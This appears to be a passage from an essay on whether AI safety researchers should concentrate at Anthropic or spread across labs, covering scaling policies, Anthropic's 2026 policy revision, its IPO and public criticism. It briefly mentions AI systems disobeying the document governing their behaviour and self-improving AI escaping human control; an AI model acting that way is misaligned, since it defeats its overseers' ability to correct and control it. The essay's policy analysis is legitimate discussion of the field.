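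Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic, so "a few months" understates the gap. That same month, sixteen companies at a government summit in Seoul promised to write such frameworks. Pressure from governments may therefore explain the timing just as well as Anthropic's example does. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework also contained no commitments, so even if it copied the form of Anthropic's policy, it did not copy its strictness.

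Still, the policies are the clearest case in which it mattered that safety researchers ran a company. Only a developer could adopt such a policy and show competitors that it could keep selling AI while following it. A nonprofit could have drafted the text, though, and METR did suggest wording for some such commitments.

### What other developers went without

Xu argued for spreading safety researchers out mainly because Google might build the most capable models. Google had plenty of talent and owned its computers, while Anthropic rented computers and could be in trouble if a supplier decided to keep them for itself. Xu had also heard that many safety researchers joined Anthropic without considering Google DeepMind, though he had no first-hand evidence. If Google builds the most dangerous system, safety researchers at Anthropic help only to the extent that Google uses their work.

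The reply that Google DeepMind is too big to influence does not fully address Xu's worry. One reader pointed out that research is useful wherever it happens, as long as someone publishes it. Another reader thought people overestimated Anthropic's advantage, because Google DeepMind had written more about international coordination and had engaged publicly with arguments that AGI could be catastrophic. Google DeepMind's safety team also grew quickly while Anthropic was hiring, so Anthropic cannot have absorbed all the available people. Xu's worry is stronger if it is about experienced people, whom Google lacked for years after Olah left.

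Some would spread researchers much more widely. *Don't just aim for frontier labs* cites cybersecurity, whose specialists work throughout the economy and not mainly at the companies that build the underlying tools. The comparison is limited because, although work on how to use models safely can happen almost anywhere, some alignment research needs a developer's cooperation. A bank can defend its own network, but it cannot retrain a model it rents from Anthropic or inspect the internals of one Google has not released.

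Concentration can also make a group less critical of itself. Carlsmith listed the risks of groupthink, reluctance to speak against Anthropic, unhealthy competition for status and dependence on a single point of failure. He called these risks real and said he was mostly "biting the bullet" by joining. He joined because he thought helping to write the document that sets out how Claude should behave suited him better than the alternatives, and that having many colleagues who shared his concerns had advantages too.

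Under the terms he negotiated, he needs Anthropic's approval to write about his work there, but he can publish on other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He planned to manage his finances so that he could easily leave or cope with his shares losing their value. He acknowledged that informal pressure from colleagues could still affect what he wrote, and that people change their views to match those around them.

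A public resignation in September 2026 offers some evidence of how freely Anthropic's staff speak. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, had quit publicly. Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no competitor to be as careful.

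Two of Anthropic's senior safety researchers then agreed with parts of his message. Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that could nudge them towards better behaviour. Working at Anthropic does not seem to have silenced either man. However, both stayed, and their statements were mainly about dangers common to the whole industry. An employee might find it harder to criticise a particular decision by Anthropic.

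Researchers can also share a blind spot even if they work for different employers. In the comments on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a critic estimated that about 60% of the talent and money in AI safety had gone into plans built around if-then commitments, including organisations to test for dangerous abilities and government posts to write the rules. The critic had wanted direct limits on AI development instead. Others thought 60% was too high because many people had been working on reducing or understanding misalignment, and nobody offered a proper count. But several organisations had clearly relied on the same approach, and moving from Anthropic to one of the others would not have added variety.

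### Products and the race

Safety researchers at a company may also drift towards work that its products need. Carlsmith's work on the document that governs Claude's behaviour could be an example, because the document also shapes what customers get. He conceded that much of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey such a document, in which case improving its wording would not help much. He still thought the work worth doing, partly because even an obedient system could do great harm by following badly chosen instructions.

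Work on products is not always a distraction, though. Google's AGI safety team probably came late to useful research because it avoided current models. Company control over what researchers may publish is a greater risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have the same commercial reason as Google DeepMind to hold back papers that expose weaknesses in their products.

The most serious charge is that the researchers who left Google Brain to make AI safer helped speed up its development. Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Carlsmith acknowledged that Amodei's work on the early GPT models contributed meaningfully to accelerating AI. Anthropic then became another competitor at the frontier. Carlsmith found at least some evidence that early investors thought Anthropic was committed to staying behind the frontier. He thought the company's reluctance was sincere, since it had taken costly steps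 to hold back, but the company eventually stopped holding back. He did not equate this with breaking a promise, but said it would count against Anthropic if it had in fact promised.

Anthropic's defenders answer that other companies would have raced anyway. This is plausible for the period after ChatGPT, when Google and Meta had ample money and their own reasons to race. It is less convincing for 2019 and 2020, when few organisations were willing to spend so much on a single language model and former Google Brain researchers were helping OpenAI to do it. Nobody knows how many months they saved. The effect on safety is equally uncertain, because an earlier start also gave researchers more time to study language models before the models became very capable.

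### What survived the departures from OpenAI

Two groups of safety staff left OpenAI, the first around the end of 2020, mostly for Anthropic, and the second in 2024. If concentrating safety researchers makes their work fragile, these departures should have ended, or at least interrupted, some research.

The main lines of research survived. Olah's study of circuits continued at Anthropic. Irving had already taken his interest in debate to DeepMind, whose researchers were still working on it in 2026. OpenAI kept the 2017 method for learning from human preferences and built it into its products after Amodei and Christiano had left. Leike took his work on supervising stronger systems from OpenAI to Anthropic.

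Published ideas and experienced people can move between labs fairly easily, but a lab's promises and computing power stay behind. When OpenAI formed its superalignment team in 2023, it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to the problem over four years. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and Leike complained that his group had struggled to get enough computing power. Researchers who left for Anthropic could not take the rest of the pledge with them. OpenAI also lost people who could object from inside, as Google Brain did when Olah left.

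One benefit of the break-ups was that former staff took their experience to organisations that check on companies, which might not have happened if the groups had stayed together. One of Xu's readers mentioned Christiano, who founded a research nonprofit and then ran AI safety at the US government's institute. Beth Barnes, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, founded METR, and Irving joined the British institute. OpenAI had in effect trained people for the rest of the field. But some of them had also worked elsewhere, and several smaller teams could have trained them too.

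### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a version that no longer committed it to pausing. It gave three reasons. First, tests had proved less decisive than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that newer models are available by the end. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competition than safety. Third, some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which described the highest standard of protection against model theft as "currently not possible".

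The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires a public list of nonbinding safety goals and reports every three to six months on the overall risk from the company's models. Outside experts must review the reports in certain circumstances.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards but weakened its commitments about future ones. The old policy started from strict requirements, which Anthropic could relax if competitors did not match them. The new policy starts from weaker requirements, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

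That reverses part of the argument for concentration. In 2023 Anthropic hoped that its example would lead other companies to improve, which it calls a "race to the top". Now its own stronger measures depend partly on those of other companies. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their policies without adding Anthropic's new reports. They also noted a provision that works in the opposite direction, Anthropic's promise to try to match any competitor's more effective safeguard if it could do so at a similar cost.

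Their first reaction was rather negative, but they became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy had an escape clause in case a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. The policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive measures. They preferred an honest statement of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep. But they argued that, by Anthropic's own logic, a company that thinks only collective action can work should push harder for regulation.

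Commenters on a post by Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version of the policy, mainly debated whether people had relied on the promise. One critic said that Anthropic employees had described the policy more than a dozen times as binding the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Another said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky answered that there was probably some truth in such claims, but he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom. He had always expected a new kind of policy to change drastically, and he had written about escape clauses before.

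If researchers chose Anthropic because of the pledge, the company gathered them partly on terms it could change alone. How many did so is unknown. Carlsmith, at least, knew of this risk when he joined, since he had already written that voluntary policies were a weak safeguard because companies could revise them as competition increased.

The episode also differs from the disputes at OpenAI, where Leike thought managers had put products ahead of safety staff. At Anthropic, someone with a long record of concern about AI risk wrote the new policy and defended it in public. Gathering safety-minded people there seems to have given them real power. If they used it badly, a shared mistake or financial interest is a more likely cause than a lack of influence. A reader of Karnofsky's post pointed out that both Amodei and Karnofsky stood to become billionaires when Anthropic sold shares to the public,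 Karnofsky through his wife.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single developer could slow down without regulation. If they are right, a stronger safety group at Google Brain would not have made Google pause.

### The statement of November 2026

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest initial public offering on record. The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a statement that more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

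*The MisAnthropic Statement* calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety also cited the February policy change and accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

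Irving was among the signatories, so one of the researchers who left Google Brain for OpenAI now publicly opposes the company that others in that group founded. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, also signed, although the institute's index ranks Anthropic first. The two positions are compatible, because a company can be ahead of its competitors and still be unsafe. Mowshowitz (2026) had made much the same point in October in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writing that Anthropic could be the best available option and still not be good enough.

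The signatories disagree about what should have happened instead. Some want AI development to stop, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to speed it up and Igor Babuschkin co-founded a competitor, xAI. The statement is therefore good evidence of how widely people distrust Anthropic's claims about itself, but it gives little reason to think that safety researchers should have stayed at Google. Its charge that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledge is also overstated. Anthropic did weaken the pledge, but it published a long explanation the same day.

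In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for regulation, asked why anyone should trust Anthropic after it secretly circulated a draft bill to lawmakers. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026), Amodei replied that the strategy had always been a race to the top, in which a company that builds AI responsibly raises the standard for everyone. The spread of scaling policies between 2023 and 2025 supports this claim, but the leaked bill is harder to reconcile with it. Mowshowitz judged the bill stronger in some ways than an existing proposal and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

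The share sale makes the field's dependence on Anthropic more visible. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company told investors its views on safety might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, so the warning doesn't mean Anthropic expects this to happen. But if it did happen, it would affect many of the field's researchers. Public shareholders could also put pressure on the company. A reader of Carlsmith's post noted that a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic controlled three of the company's five board seats in late 2024, but that a large enough majority of voting shareholders might be able to change the trust's powers.

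### How much of the benefit reaches Google

Google can use much of the research that is now done at other labs. Its chatbots are trained on human preferences, its interpretability team built on Anthropic's papers, and its Frontier Safety Framework resembles Anthropic's policy. Google did not pay the salaries for the original work at OpenAI and Anthropic, and it later hired Irving and Nanda.

Google benefits from the published research only because it has people who can use it. Without a safety team at DeepMind, the papers on sparse autoencoders would have been of little practical value to Google. Google's researchers also cannot repeat Anthropic's published experiments on Claude without access to the model's internals, and they do not see the failed attempts that were never published.

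In March 2025, the New York Times reported on court filings showing that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights or board seat. At the price of the November share sale, each 1% of Anthropic was worth $15 billion, so Google has probably made far more money from the researchers who left than it spent on them. It could use the profit to hire safety researchers, although nothing obliges it to.

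The shares in Anthropic and the published research don't give Google a say in what Anthropic studies. Google also still depends on its own safety staff to object when its managers decide whether to release a Gemini model.
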